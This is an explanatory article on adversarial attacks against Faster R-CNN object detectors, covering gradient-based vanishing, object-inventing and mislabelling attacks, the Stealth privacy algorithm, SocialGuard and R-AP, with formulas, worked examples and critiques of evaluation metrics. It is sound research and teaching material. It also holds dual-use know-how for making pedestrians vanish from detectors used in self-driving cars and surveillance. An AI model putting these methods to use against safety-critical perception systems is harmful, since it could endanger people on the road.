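# Adversarial stealth attacks on object detectors built on Faster R-CNN

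## How Faster R-CNN finds objects and what an attack on it changes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label ("person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Video surveillance, vehicle counting and self-driving cars depend on detectors. Faster R-CNN, published in 2015 by Shaoqing Ren, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Jian Sun, is among the most widely studied. It works in two stages. A first network proposes regions of the image that may hold an object of any kind, and a second network gives each region a class or discards it as background.

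Like other neural networks, Faster R-CNN can fail on a photo that looks ordinary. Someone who knows the network can compute a small change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes it err. In a vanishing attack, the perturbation makes the detector return no box for an object that is clearly in the photo. A shift of a few brightness levels can remove a pedestrian from the output, and following one photo through the detector makes it easier to see why.

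### From pixels to proposals

Ren, He and colleagues (2015) use a 1000 by 600 pixel photo as their typical case in *Faster R-CNN*. Suppose the photo shows a street with one pedestrian.

The photo first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (small filters that slide over the image). The backbone outputs the feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a few hundred numbers describing the image around it. Each position corresponds to 16 pixels along each side of the photo, so the map is about 60 by 40 positions. But the numbers at each position also depend on pixels well outside that area. With VGG-16, the larger of the two backbones in the paper, the small window that the next stage slides over the map covers an area 228 pixels across in the photo. An attacker can therefore change the features at a pedestrian's position by altering only pixels on the wall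 behind.

The detector places nine anchors at every position. These are reference boxes with areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, each in a square, a tall and a wide version. A 60 × 40 grid of positions therefore has 21,600 anchors, which Ren and colleagues round to 20,000.

The region proposal network (RPN) then computes two things for each anchor. One is an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that the box holds an object of some class. The other is a set of four offsets that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object:

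$$t_x=\frac{x-x_a}{w_a},\quad t_y=\frac{y-y_a}{h_a},\quad t_w=\log\frac{w}{w_a},\quad t_h=\log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

Here x, y, w and h are the centre coordinates, width and height of the adjusted box, and the subscript a marks the anchor. For an anchor 128 pixels wide and centred at x = 400, a t_x of 0.25 moves the centre 32 pixels to the right, and a t_w of 0.1 widens the box to about 141 pixels.

Most of these boxes are near-copies of one another. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two squares 128 pixels wide and one grid position apart have an IoU of 14,336 / 18,432 = 0.78, with both areas in pixels. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds 0.7, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. This leaves about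 2,000 proposals. At test time the detector passes only the 300 with the highest objectness to the next stage, or roughly one anchor in seventy.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that an attack would achieve little by only scrambling the ranking of the RPN's boxes. They kept a second stage fixed and fed it RPN boxes drawn at random, ignoring the scores. With 300 random boxes, the detector's mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score) was 51.4%, against 56.8% with the 300 best-ranked. The gap grew large only with 100 boxes, at 44.6% against 55.1%. Presumably so many boxes cover each object that even a random draw includes a few. To make the pedestrian vanish at this stage, an attack has to push practically all of the pedestrian's boxes below the background boxes, which is much harder than scrambling the order.

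### The second stage and the final threshold

The second stage comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which took its proposals from a separate program. That program needed about 1.5 seconds per image, while the RPN needs 10 milliseconds, which is why the newer detector is called "Faster". For each proposal, the second stage takes the matching rectangle of the feature map, divides it into a grid of, for example, 7 by 7 cells, and keeps the largest value in each cell, so that proposals of every size become inputs of the same size. Further layers turn each input into K + 1 probabilities, one for each of the K classes and one for background, and a new set of four offsets per class. NMS then runs again, separately for each class.

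Finally, the detector discards detections whose confidence is below a set threshold. Ren and colleagues used 0.6 for the example images in their paper. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) uses 0.20 for its pedestrian-removal tests. A pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4 would be missing at a threshold of 0.6 but present at 0.20, so a vanishing attack's success rate means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

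Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) point out in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* that suppressing only the pedestrian's best box can also fail, because an overlapping box that NMS would otherwise have deleted may survive in its place. They count a person as vanished only if no remaining person box matches the original at an IoU of 0.5.

### The training loss of the region proposal network

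The objectness scores are a product of training, and the training loss matters here because attacks reuse it, often with a single sign or label changed. A loss is one number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Ren and colleagues build the RPN's loss for one image from two terms, S for the objectness scores and B for the boxes:

$$L=S+\lambda B,\qquad S=\frac{\sum_i \ell(p_i,p_i^*)}{N_{cls}},\qquad B=\frac{\sum_i p_i^*\,r(t_i,t_i^*)}{N_{reg}}$$

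- i is the number of the anchor.
- p_i is the objectness score of anchor i, and p_i* is the right answer: 1 for an object, 0 for background.
- t_i stands for the four predicted offsets, and t_i* for the offsets that would fit the true box exactly.
- ℓ is the log loss. It equals −log p_i for an object and −log(1 − p_i) for background, so a confident mistake costs a lot.
- r adds up the errors in the four offsets. An error d costs 0.5d² if it is smaller than 1, and |d| − 0.5 beyond that. The factor p_i* in front switches this term off for background anchors, which have no true box to fit.
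- N_cls is 256, the number of anchors in one training step. N_reg is about 2,400, the number of grid positions.
- λ balances the two terms. At the default of 10 they weigh about the same, and the choice is not delicate: mAP stayed between 67.2% and 69.9% as λ went from 0.1 to 100.

An anchor is labelled 1 if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is labelled 0 if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box. Anchors in between are not used in training. For a square object 256 pixels wide, centred on a grid position, thirteen anchors have an IoU above 0.7. A vanishing attack on the RPN must therefore lower at least thirteen high scores, plus those of the in-between anchors, which were not trained to score near either 0 or 1.

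The second stage has a loss of the same two-part build, with the log loss running over K + 1 classes instead of two.

### One gradient step on the image

Training adjusts the weights of the network so that the loss falls. It finds the direction with the gradient, the list of derivatives that give, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small increase. But the loss depends on the pixels as well as on the weights, and nothing prevents anyone from taking the derivatives with respect to the pixels. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, set the two procedures side by side. Training holds the image fixed and updates the weights W. The attack holds the weights fixed and updates the image x′:

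$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_t}\qquad\qquad x'_{t+1}=\Pi\!\left[x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L^*}{\partial x'_t}\right)\right]$$

α is the step size, L* is the loss measured against the output the attacker wants, and Π trims the result so that the total change stays within a set limit.

Suppose the attacker's target is an empty list of detections, and the derivative of L* is +0.02 at a pixel with a brightness of 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the pixel would raise the loss, so the step darkens it by the fixed amount α = 0.008, to 0.492. The step uses only the sign of the derivative, not its size. It changes all 1.8 million colour values of the 1000 by 600 photo at once. Each change is tiny, but to a first approximation they all lower the loss, so the total reduction is large.

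Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the single-step version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took its success as evidence that neural networks behave too linearly to resist many small changes that push the output in the same direction. One image classifier they tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

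Some published versions of the formula add the step and others subtract it, and both are correct. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that adding the step increases the loss for the true label, while subtracting it decreases the loss for a label the attacker has chosen.

A single step is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual refinement, which takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the same overall limit. Chow and colleagues took ten steps of 0.008 with a limit of 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so the clipping can take effect from the fourth step. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, their vanishing attack cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31%. That experiment covered YOLOv3 and SSD, which have no proposal stage, but the group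 extended the method to Faster R-CNN a few months later.

In Faster R-CNN, gradients can flow from the final class scores back to the pixels. Girshick designed the second stage's pooling step to pass derivatives back to whichever feature supplied the largest value in a cell, so that training could reach the early layers. An attacker extends the same path to the image. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is an obstacle because it deletes boxes outright and gives no smooth quantity to differentiate. Attacks therefore commonly work on the scores before NMS, as do the adaptive attacks in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending the detectors of self-driving cars.

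### What the attacker knows, may change and aims for

All of this assumes white-box access, which Xu and colleagues say includes the detector's architecture, parameters, gradients and post-processing. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and gradients, but can query the model and learn from its outputs. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also affects the real target.

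A paper may call an attack black-box even though preparing it required access to the model. Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that can be added to any photo. For one detector, computing the pattern took 8 hours and applying it took 0.00136 seconds per image. This method lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 14.16%, a weaker result than with a pattern fitted to each photo. They call this a black-box attack because applying the pattern requires no access to the model. But they trained the pattern on the same detector they attacked, so the result overstates what an attacker with no access could achieve.

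Limiting the size of the change keeps attacks comparable. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that change. An L∞ limit of 0.031 allows a faint texture over the whole photo, while a limit on L0 alone allows garish colours in a small area, which is closer to an adversarial patch, which can be printed.

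As for goals, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, the paper that brought in Faster R-CNN, distinguish three specific ones besides causing errors of any sort:

- **Vanishing.** The attack lowers the objectness part of the loss with an empty scene as the target: $x' \leftarrow \Pi[x'-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{obj}(x',\varnothing))]$.
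- **Inventing objects.** The formula is the same with a plus in place of the minus. The detector then returns a crowd of boxes around nothing.
- **Mislabelling.** The target keeps the correct boxes and swaps a class label. In the paper's example a stop sign becomes an umbrella while the detector still finds the person and the car.

In the YOLOv3 test, attacks with each of the three goals reduced mAP to similarly low levels. It fell to 1.41% when the attack invented objects, and to 1.73% or 4.58% when it mislabelled them, depending on the false class chosen. A low mAP after an attack therefore does not show that objects vanished. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues also measure a separate success rate, which is the share of objects detected in the clean photo that no box covers in the altered one.

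### Two senses of stealth, and how to measure them

In this field, "stealth" can mean that the detector returns no box for an object or that people looking at the photo don't notice the change. A patterned sweater may defeat a detector, but people can easily see the pattern. Faint noise can escape people's notice and still leave every box in place. A larger limit on the change makes an attack succeed more often but also makes it easier to spot, a trade-off that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes for the gradient sign method. The Stealth algorithm, which attacks the region proposals of Faster R-CNN, sets the strength of its perturbation with a multiplier called cloak thickness.

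The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, all the boxes that the detector returns across a test set are ranked by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. For example, if three classes have APs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then mAP = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6.

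Because mAP averages over classes, it can hide a severe failure in one of them. An attack that suppresses every person detection on a 20-class benchmark and leaves the other classes unaffected lowers mAP by at most 5 percentage points.

The figure also depends on how closely a box must match the true one. PASCAL VOC requires an IoU of 0.5, while COCO, a larger benchmark with 80 classes, averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. On the same COCO photos, the same original Faster R-CNN model scored 42.7% at the 0.5 threshold and 21.9% averaged over all ten, so comparing results across papers requires first checking which measure each one used.

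To estimate how noticeable the changes are to people, many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original. It is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) between the two images: PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE). If every value in the photo changes by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.1 dB. If every value changes by only 2 levels, the PSNR is 42.1 dB.

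PSNR is a rather poor measure of how visible a change is to people. A change of 80 levels in 1% of the pixels also has an MSE of 64 and scores the same 30.1 dB, although a compact blotch of that strength would be obvious. PSNR is informative about faint noise spread over a whole image but close to useless for concentrated patterns.

### Faster R-CNN beside other detectors in 2026

Two other families of detectors are now used alongside Faster R-CNN. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO series and SSD predict boxes and classes in a single pass, without a separate proposal stage. Transformer detectors such as DETR use an encoder-decoder network that, according to *Out-of-the-box* (2025), needs neither region proposals nor NMS.

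Attack research still usually uses Faster R-CNN to represent two-stage detectors. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, call it a standard detector in the attack literature and test it next to DETR. Without an attack, DETR had the higher AP on PASCAL VOC (47.5% against 41.0%), but Faster R-CNN had the higher AP on the driving dataset BDD100K (32.8% against 26.7%), so it is not simply an obsolete target. *Fast Object Removal Attacks* pairs it with YOLO26, a recent YOLO model, to test whether an attack depends on the architecture, and *AdROD* extends its defence from YOLO to Faster R-CNN for a similar reason. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) attacks Faster R-CNN in infrared images with a loss that acts on the RPN and the second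 stage together, reducing the detector's AP from 1.0 to 0.2051. These studies are not evidence of how many working cameras run Faster R-CNN, since laboratories choose it partly because earlier laboratories did.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks* uses a modified version of the 2015 model, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. The pyramid supplies feature maps at several resolutions instead of one, so the count of 20,000 anchors no longer applies. The sequence of proposals, classification and thresholds is the same.

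Results on Faster R-CNN may not hold for transformer-based detectors such as DETR. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) compares attacks on DETR and finds that perturbations computed on substitute models do little damage, while those computed on DETR itself do far more. Earlier work also observed that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to DETR and related models.

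## How the Stealth algorithm suppresses region proposals

*Protecting Privacy in Shared Photos via Adversarial Examples Based Stealth* (Liu, Zhang and Yu, 2017) introduced the Stealth algorithm, one of the earlier attacks on the RPN. Companies can run a detector over everything a user uploads to a social platform to work out what that user likes and might buy. To prevent this, the algorithm alters each photo before upload so that a detector finds nothing in it but friends see no difference. Liu, Zhang and Yu compare this effect to an invisible cloak. They tested the algorithm on two versions of Faster R-CNN, so their results are weak evidence about the models that platforms use today.

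### Why attack the first stage

Suppose a photo shows a man, his dog and a bicycle. The RPN's objectness score doesn't distinguish between classes, so a single attack on it can in principle suppress all three objects. If no proposal covers the dog, the second stage never examines it. Such an attack suits someone who wants to hide every object in a photo, whatever they are.

*SocialGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method with the same purpose that works on the second stage, which takes more bookkeeping. The program first runs the detector to list the classes present in the photo. It then changes the pixels so that every proposal looks more like some absent class, for example "giraffe". It switches to a different absent class at each iteration, because the detector would eventually report giraffes if the program kept pushing towards them. It stops when the highest class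 score of any box is below the detection threshold. The extra work allows a variant in which users choose which objects to disguise and as what, while Stealth can only try to hide everything.

### One round of the algorithm

Stealth is a white-box attack, and each round has four steps:

1. The photo passes through the backbone and the RPN, which gives every anchor i an objectness score p_i and four offsets t_i.
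2. The program computes the RPN's training loss with two alterations. The negative of the predicted offsets, −t_i, replaces the true offsets, and the predicted score p_i replaces the 0-or-1 label in front of the box term.
3. It takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels.
4. It multiplies the gradient by the cloak thickness and subtracts the result from the photo.

The next round starts from the altered photo. In the notation of the original training loss, with x for the photo and ε for the cloak thickness, a round amounts to:

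$$L_{st}=\frac{\sum_i \ell(p_i,p_i^*)}{N_{cls}}+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i p_i\,r(t_i,-t_i)}{N_{reg}},\qquad x\leftarrow x-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial L_{st}}{\partial x}$$

Users can adjust the cloak thickness, which multiplies the gradient. A pixel with ten times the derivative therefore changes ten times as much, whereas the sign method changes every pixel by the same amount. Doubling the thickness doubles every change in a round, which quadruples the mean squared error and lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

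The thickness does not limit the total change to a photo. Changes from successive rounds add up, and gradients differ between photos, so the same thickness can barely change one photo and visibly alter another. A user who cares about image quality would have to check the result or add a separate limit.

### Where the negated offsets lead

Offsets fit a box to an object, so negating them should push the box off it. Liu and colleagues also assume that the RPN discards proposals whose score is below a threshold, so a successful attack would stop the RPN from supplying boxes. Xue and colleagues likewise describe the mechanism as a perturbation that suppresses the generation of bounding boxes.

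The formula only partly supports this explanation. The analysis below is an independent reading of the formula, not a finding by Liu and colleagues.

Suppose an anchor is 128 pixels wide and its centre lies 32 pixels to the left of the centre of an object of the same size. The RPN predicts t_x = 0.25, which moves the box exactly onto the object. Without this offset, the anchor's IoU with the object would be 0.60. Reversing the offset to t_x = −0.25 would put the box's centre 64 pixels to the left of the object's and reduce the IoU to 0.33, too low to count as a match.

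But the program recomputes the target in every round. Once t_x has shrunk to 0.15, the target is −0.15, and at 0.05 it is −0.05. The box term therefore always pulls the offset towards zero, and if a step overshoots slightly, the next one pulls it back. Treating −t_i as a constant when taking the derivative changes the size of the pull by a factor of two but not its direction. Over many small rounds, the box term tends to turn proposals back into bare anchors. Only a very large step would move them far past the anchor.

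Ren and colleagues tested a detector on bare anchors by switching off the RPN's offsets and passing the resulting boxes to a second stage that shared no features with the RPN. With 300 proposals, mAP fell from 56.8% to 52.1%, and with 1,000 bare anchors it was 51.3%. This supports their conclusion that anchors alone are not good enough for accurate detection, but a loss of about five points is far too small to account for every object in a photo going undetected.

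This term has the least effect on the anchors that matter most. If a square object 256 pixels wide is centred on a grid position, the square anchor of that size at the same position fits it perfectly. The anchor's correct offsets are all zero, so negating them changes nothing. The same anchor one position to the side needs a correction of 16 pixels. Even if the attack fully reversed that correction, the box would be 32 pixels off and have an IoU of 0.78, which is still above the 0.7 threshold for labelling an anchor as an object during RPN training.

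The idea that misplaced boxes drop out has two further problems. First, the RPN computes scores and offsets in separate layers that take the same features as input, so moving a box does not in itself lower its score. Second, the original Faster R-CNN selects proposals by rank, so if a perturbation lowered all the scores by the same amount, the same 300 proposals would still reach the second stage.

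### The objectness score and the unclear label

The factor p_i in front of the box term is a more promising route to suppression. In ordinary training this factor is the correct label, which the network can't influence, but in Stealth it is the network's own objectness score, which depends on the pixels. The loss can therefore fall if either the offsets or the score shrinks. The derivative of the box term with respect to p_i is λr/N_reg, which is never negative, so descending the loss pushes the score down wherever the offsets are not zero.

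How much this matters depends on the first term of the loss, where the label p_i* is not clearly specified. This gap is serious, for example, for an anchor with a score of 0.9, t_x = 0.25 and its other three offsets at zero, when the loss uses the original detector's default weights.

- **The box term.** The error is d = 0.5, so r = 0.5 · 0.5² = 0.125. The derivative with respect to the score is 10 · 0.125 / 2,400, or about 0.0005.
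- **The first term with the label "background" (0).** Its derivative is 1 / (1 − 0.9) / 256, or about 0.039. It lowers the score too, and it is 75 times as strong as the box term.
- **The first term with the label "object" (1).** Its derivative is −1 / 0.9 / 256, or about −0.0043. It raises the score, and it is about eight times as strong as the box term.

With a background label, Stealth essentially attacks objectness directly, and the negated offsets contribute very little. With an object label, each step would tend to make the RPN more confident that the object is there. The box term would outweigh this effect only if the offset error r exceeded about 1.04. With a single non-zero offset, the predicted box would have to be more than three quarters of an anchor width away, and no well-fitting anchor is that far off.

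The good test results make a background label more likely but don't confirm it, because the attack could also succeed through the second stage. The RPN and the second stage use the same feature map, so a perturbation computed on the RPN's loss also changes the features the second stage uses to classify each proposal. The second stage could therefore miss an object even if the RPN proposed it.

Running the second stage on the altered photo's feature map, but with the proposals from the untouched photo, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the objects still vanished, the missing proposals could not be the reason.

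Other attacks on the RPN have clearer objectives. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) uses a loss with nearly the same structure, in which the predicted score also multiplies the box term. However, its target for the score is explicitly background, and it pulls the boxes towards a predefined displacement. A fixed displacement can distort even a well-fitting box, unlike a target that flips around zero. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) also uses a loss term that explicitly lowers the scores of proposals on objects.

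### What privacy insurance measures

To judge their results, Liu and colleagues defined a measure called privacy insurance (PI). For each class k, let n_k be the number of boxes that the detector returns on the original photos, right or wrong, and let c_k be the number of correct boxes left on the altered ones. With K classes:

$$PI=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

A PI of 1 means no correct boxes are left. Suppose the detector returns 100 boxes for a single class before the attack, of which 80 are correct, and 8 correct boxes remain afterwards. PI is then 1 − 8/100 = 0.92.

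If the photos are left unaltered, the 80 correct boxes remain and PI is 1 − 80/100 = 0.20 rather than zero. This happens because PI counts the detector's own false alarms as protection. A worse detector would give a higher starting value, so PI figures from different detectors have different baselines.

The share of correct boxes that the attack removed would be a better measure. It follows from PI if one knows q, the share of the original boxes that were correct:

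$$\text{share removed}=1-\frac{1-PI}{q}$$

In the example, this is 1 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.90, and for untouched photos it is 0, as it should be. The correction is larger when PI is lower.

PI has a second weakness, which concerns wrong labels. An object in an altered photo can end up in one of four ways:

- No proposal covers the object, so the second stage never examines it.
- A proposal covers it, but the second stage classifies the region as background.
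- The detector returns a box around the object with the wrong class.
- The detector returns a box with the right class.

Only the last of these lowers PI. The first two fit the name "stealth" because the detector returns nothing. A wrong label protects less because the box still shows that something is there, and where. If the detector labels a man as a dining table, an advertiser may draw the wrong conclusion, but anyone who inspects the boxed region will see the man.

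Xue and colleagues adopt the Stealth paper's geometric picture of these outcomes. They treat a box's features as a point in a space divided into classes. A perturbation moves the point. If the point crosses a boundary, the detector discards the box or gives it another class. Otherwise, the attack fails. This picture is helpful for the second stage, which assigns classes, but it explains less about the RPN, which only separates objects from background.

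Their own main measure, the share of photos in which the detector returns no boxes, is stricter than PI because even one mislabelled object makes the attack on that photo a failure. This share was 96.1% on 1,000 photos from COCO and 99.3% on 1,000 from PASCAL VOC 2007. They also divide the total number of boxes after the attack by the total before it. Untouched photos score 100% on this ratio however many false alarms the detector makes, which removes PI's baseline problem. The attack reduced the ratio to 0.57% on COCO and 0.07% on PASCAL VOC.

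When the goal is to disguise chosen objects, though, Xue and colleagues also count a wrong label as a success. All of these measures, including PI, depend on the confidence threshold, which is 0.3 for their main results. In the disguise test, the detector correctly identified 0.42% of the chosen objects at a threshold of 0.4, but 4.53% at 0.2. An attack that stops as soon as every score is just below one threshold may still fail against a detector with a lower one.

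### Results on PASCAL VOC 2007

Liu and colleagues tested Stealth on nearly 5,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. They used two versions of Faster R-CNN, one with VGG-16 as its backbone and one with ZF, a smaller network named after Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. The two stages share 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16 and 5 in ZF. The table gives PI for attacks computed and tested on the same network.

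| | ZF | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 classes | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Person | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Dog | 0.23 | 0.95 |

The overall figures are high and close together, but those for individual classes are not. For people, presumably what most users want to hide, PI is 0.93 with VGG-16 but only 0.70 with ZF, which means the number of correctly detected people after the ZF attack was still 30% of the number of person boxes before it.

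The attack failed almost completely on dogs with ZF. If one in five of the original dog boxes was wrong, a PI of 0.23 means that the attack removed only 4% of the correct ones. Even if every original box was right, it removed at most 23%. On VGG-16, it removed about 94% of the correct dog boxes, again assuming that one in five of the original boxes was wrong.

Dogs also account for the whole difference between the two networks. The other 19 classes average about 0.85 on both. The overall PI obscures this failure, just as mAP can, which is a problem for a user whose photos are mostly of dogs.

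This gap is odd for an attack on the RPN, whose scores ignore class. The cause seems to lie in the features that ZF learned, because the attack nearly always worked on VGG-16, which processed the same dogs with the same set of anchors. For the same reason, the gap probably isn't due to dogs filling so much of the photo that many anchors fit them and some survive. The class averages don't reveal the cause, but the gap is one more reason to doubt that the loss of proposals fully explains the attack's effect.

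For comparison, Xue and colleagues tested their second-stage disguise on nine classes, including people, laptops, books and mobile phones, with 300 COCO photos per class. The detector correctly identified less than 2% of the objects in every class, so the results were far more even across classes than those of Stealth on ZF. However, they used a different detector, with an Inception v2 backbone, so the difference may not be due to the choice of stage.

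### Stealth beside blur, mosaic, noise and darkening

Liu and colleagues compared Stealth with blur and mosaic, the usual ways to hide something in a photo, and with noise and darkening. They report that Stealth protected the photos better and changed their appearance the least. One of their example images has a PSNR of 43.49 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. Few people would notice this change. However, the figure comes from a single image and could have been higher or lower, since the cloak's thickness is adjustable.

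Xue and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison for their own method on 500 COCO photos. Their figures make it clear how little the ordinary edits achieve:

| Change to the photo | Photos with no box left | Boxes left, as a share of those before | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 0.6% | 100% | 8.46 dB |
| Gaussian blur | 0.4% | 100% | 24.08 dB |
| Noise | 0.8% | 95.55% | 22.68 dB |
| Mosaic | 2.2% | 78.19% | 23.87 dB |
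| JPEG compression | 5.4% | 57.32% | 24.96 dB |
| Second-stage perturbation that hides everything | 96.2% | 0.54% | 27.16 dB |

Darkening the photos made them very hard for people to see but did not change the number of boxes. Blur and noise alter the pixels without regard to the detector's gradient, so most of the change barely affects the scores. A heavy enough blur would defeat any detector, but it would also ruin the photo.

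In the same comparison, when Xue and colleagues only made the detector mislabel chosen objects, the PSNR was 46.91 dB, a typical change of about one brightness level. When they made every box disappear, it fell to 27.16 dB, or about 11 levels. Hiding everything therefore took roughly ten times as much change on this detector as swapping labels. This makes the second weakness of PI more serious, because a measure that treats the two outcomes alike favors attacks that only swap labels, which takes less change.

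The measured PSNR of 27.16 dB also casts some doubt on the claim that the hidden photos look unaltered. Xue and colleagues limit the change to between 1 and 10 levels, depending on the setting, but they apply the limit to each iteration separately. If the total change were limited to 10 levels, the PSNR could not fall below 28.1 dB. The changes therefore added up to more than 10 levels, as can also happen in Stealth over many rounds.

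These figures don't allow a direct comparison of the two methods, because the photos, detectors and thresholds were all different. Pooled over all classes, the 0.57% ratio on COCO would give a PI of at least 0.99, clearly above Stealth's 0.85, but Stealth's example image is about 16 dB closer to its original. The journal version, *SocialGuard* (2021), claims stronger protection than "the existing work". That probably means Stealth, since in 2020 Xue and colleagues knew of no other photo protection aimed at object detectors.

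### Transfer between the two backbones

A user can't know which detector a company runs, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attack transfers between networks. They computed the perturbation on one of their two networks and ran the other on the altered photos. PI was 0.66 in one direction and 0.69 in the other, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 when they used the same network for both steps.

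The baseline matters more here. If four in five of the original boxes were correct, untouched photos would already have a PI of 0.20, and the transferred attack would have removed about 58% and 61% of the correct boxes. That is a substantial effect for an attacker who never used the second network, but it is less reassuring for the photo's owner, because a company would on average still find at least one person in a photo of three, even if people were no harder to hide than the other classes.

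Both networks were versions of Faster R-CNN, so they shared the design of the RPN and its anchors. In the original detector, Ren and colleagues also initialized both backbones with weights learned on ImageNet. The test therefore shows that a Stealth perturbation can still work when the backbone changes, but it provides no evidence about detectors without an RPN, such as YOLO or DETR.

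## Other points of attack inside the two-stage detector

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of any number that Faster R-CNN produces between the pixels and the final boxes, so the region proposals that the Stealth algorithm attacks are only one possible target. Other researchers have attacked the class scores in the second stage, the features that both stages share, and NMS. Most of these white-box attacks bring accuracy close to zero. They differ more in how they make the detector fail, which matters to an attacker who wants an object to go undetected.

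### Scores and box shapes in the RPN

Li and colleagues' Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP) also attacks the RPN but has a clearer objective than Stealth. It lowers the objectness scores directly and pulls the offsets towards a fixed, distant value, whereas the target in Stealth changes sign with the offset.

The program first selects the proposals worth attacking. It sets a switch z_j to 1 if proposal j has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and an objectness score p_j above 0.4. For all other proposals, z_j is 0. The loss is the sum of a label loss and a shape loss:

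$$L_{label}=\sum_j z_j\log p_j,\qquad L_{shape}=\sum_j z_j\sum_{k\in\{x,y,w,h\}}(t_{j,k}-\tau)^2$$

Here t_{j,k} are the four predicted offsets of proposal j, and τ is the target for all of them. Minimising the label loss makes the RPN less confident about its good proposals. The shape loss is meant to make an object's box fit badly even if its score stays high.

In each round, the program scales the gradient of the combined loss to a Euclidean length of 30 brightness levels and subtracts it from the photo. It stops after 210 rounds, or earlier if every switch is off or the PSNR drops below 30 dB.

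Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 random photos from COCO. With a VGG-16 backbone, mAP fell from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3% to 3.1% at 0.7. Random noise only lowered mAP at the 0.5 threshold to 58.7%. The deeper ResNet backbones lost a little less accuracy under R-AP, with ResNet-101 falling from 63.5% to 16.8% and ResNet-152 from 64.8% to 17.3%.

Li and colleagues report that every run lasted the full 210 rounds and ended with a PSNR above 30 dB. That PSNR is expected, because they measure it on the luminance channel, where 210 steps of length 30 cannot push it below 30.5 dB on a photo of 640 by 480 pixels. The program would have stopped early on any photo with no good proposals left, so apparently some always remained. R-AP seems to have sharply reduced the detector's accuracy without clearing the RPN's output of high-scoring boxes near objects.

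### What a target offset of 100,000 does

The size of the two losses may explain why. Li and colleagues set the target offset τ to 100,000. For an anchor 128 pixels wide, that means a shift of 12.8 million pixels. The detector also multiplies the anchor's width by e raised to the width offset, and e^100,000 has more than 43,000 digits. No photo could bring the offsets near such a target, so it only sets the direction in which the attack pushes them.

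But τ also determines how hard the shape loss pushes compared with the label loss. Take a proposal with a score of 0.9 and t_x = 0.25. The RPN obtains the score by squeezing a raw output into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function. The two losses have these slopes with respect to the raw outputs:

- **Label loss, for the score:** 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
- **Shape loss, for t_x alone:** 2 · (0.25 − 100,000), or about −200,000.

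The gradient of the shape loss with respect to a single offset is thus two million times that of the label loss with respect to the score, and there are three more offsets. The label loss's gradient can never exceed 0.6, because the switch turns off at a score of 0.4, so the ratio stays above 330,000. For the label loss to matter, the score would have to respond to the pixels hundreds of thousands of times more strongly than the offsets do. That is hard to believe, because both outputs come from neighbouring layers with the same input features. In 32-bit arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits, the label loss would barely change the total gradient.

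The scaling step then cancels the size of τ and leaves only the direction in which the summed offsets of the good proposals rise fastest. A target of 1,000 would produce practically the same perturbation. Even with a target of 2, the shape loss's gradient with respect to t_x would be 35 times as large as the label loss's gradient with respect to the score. The formula therefore implies that R-AP, as published, is almost purely an attack on box shapes. Li and colleagues did not test the two losses separately, so their results can neither confirm nor refute this.

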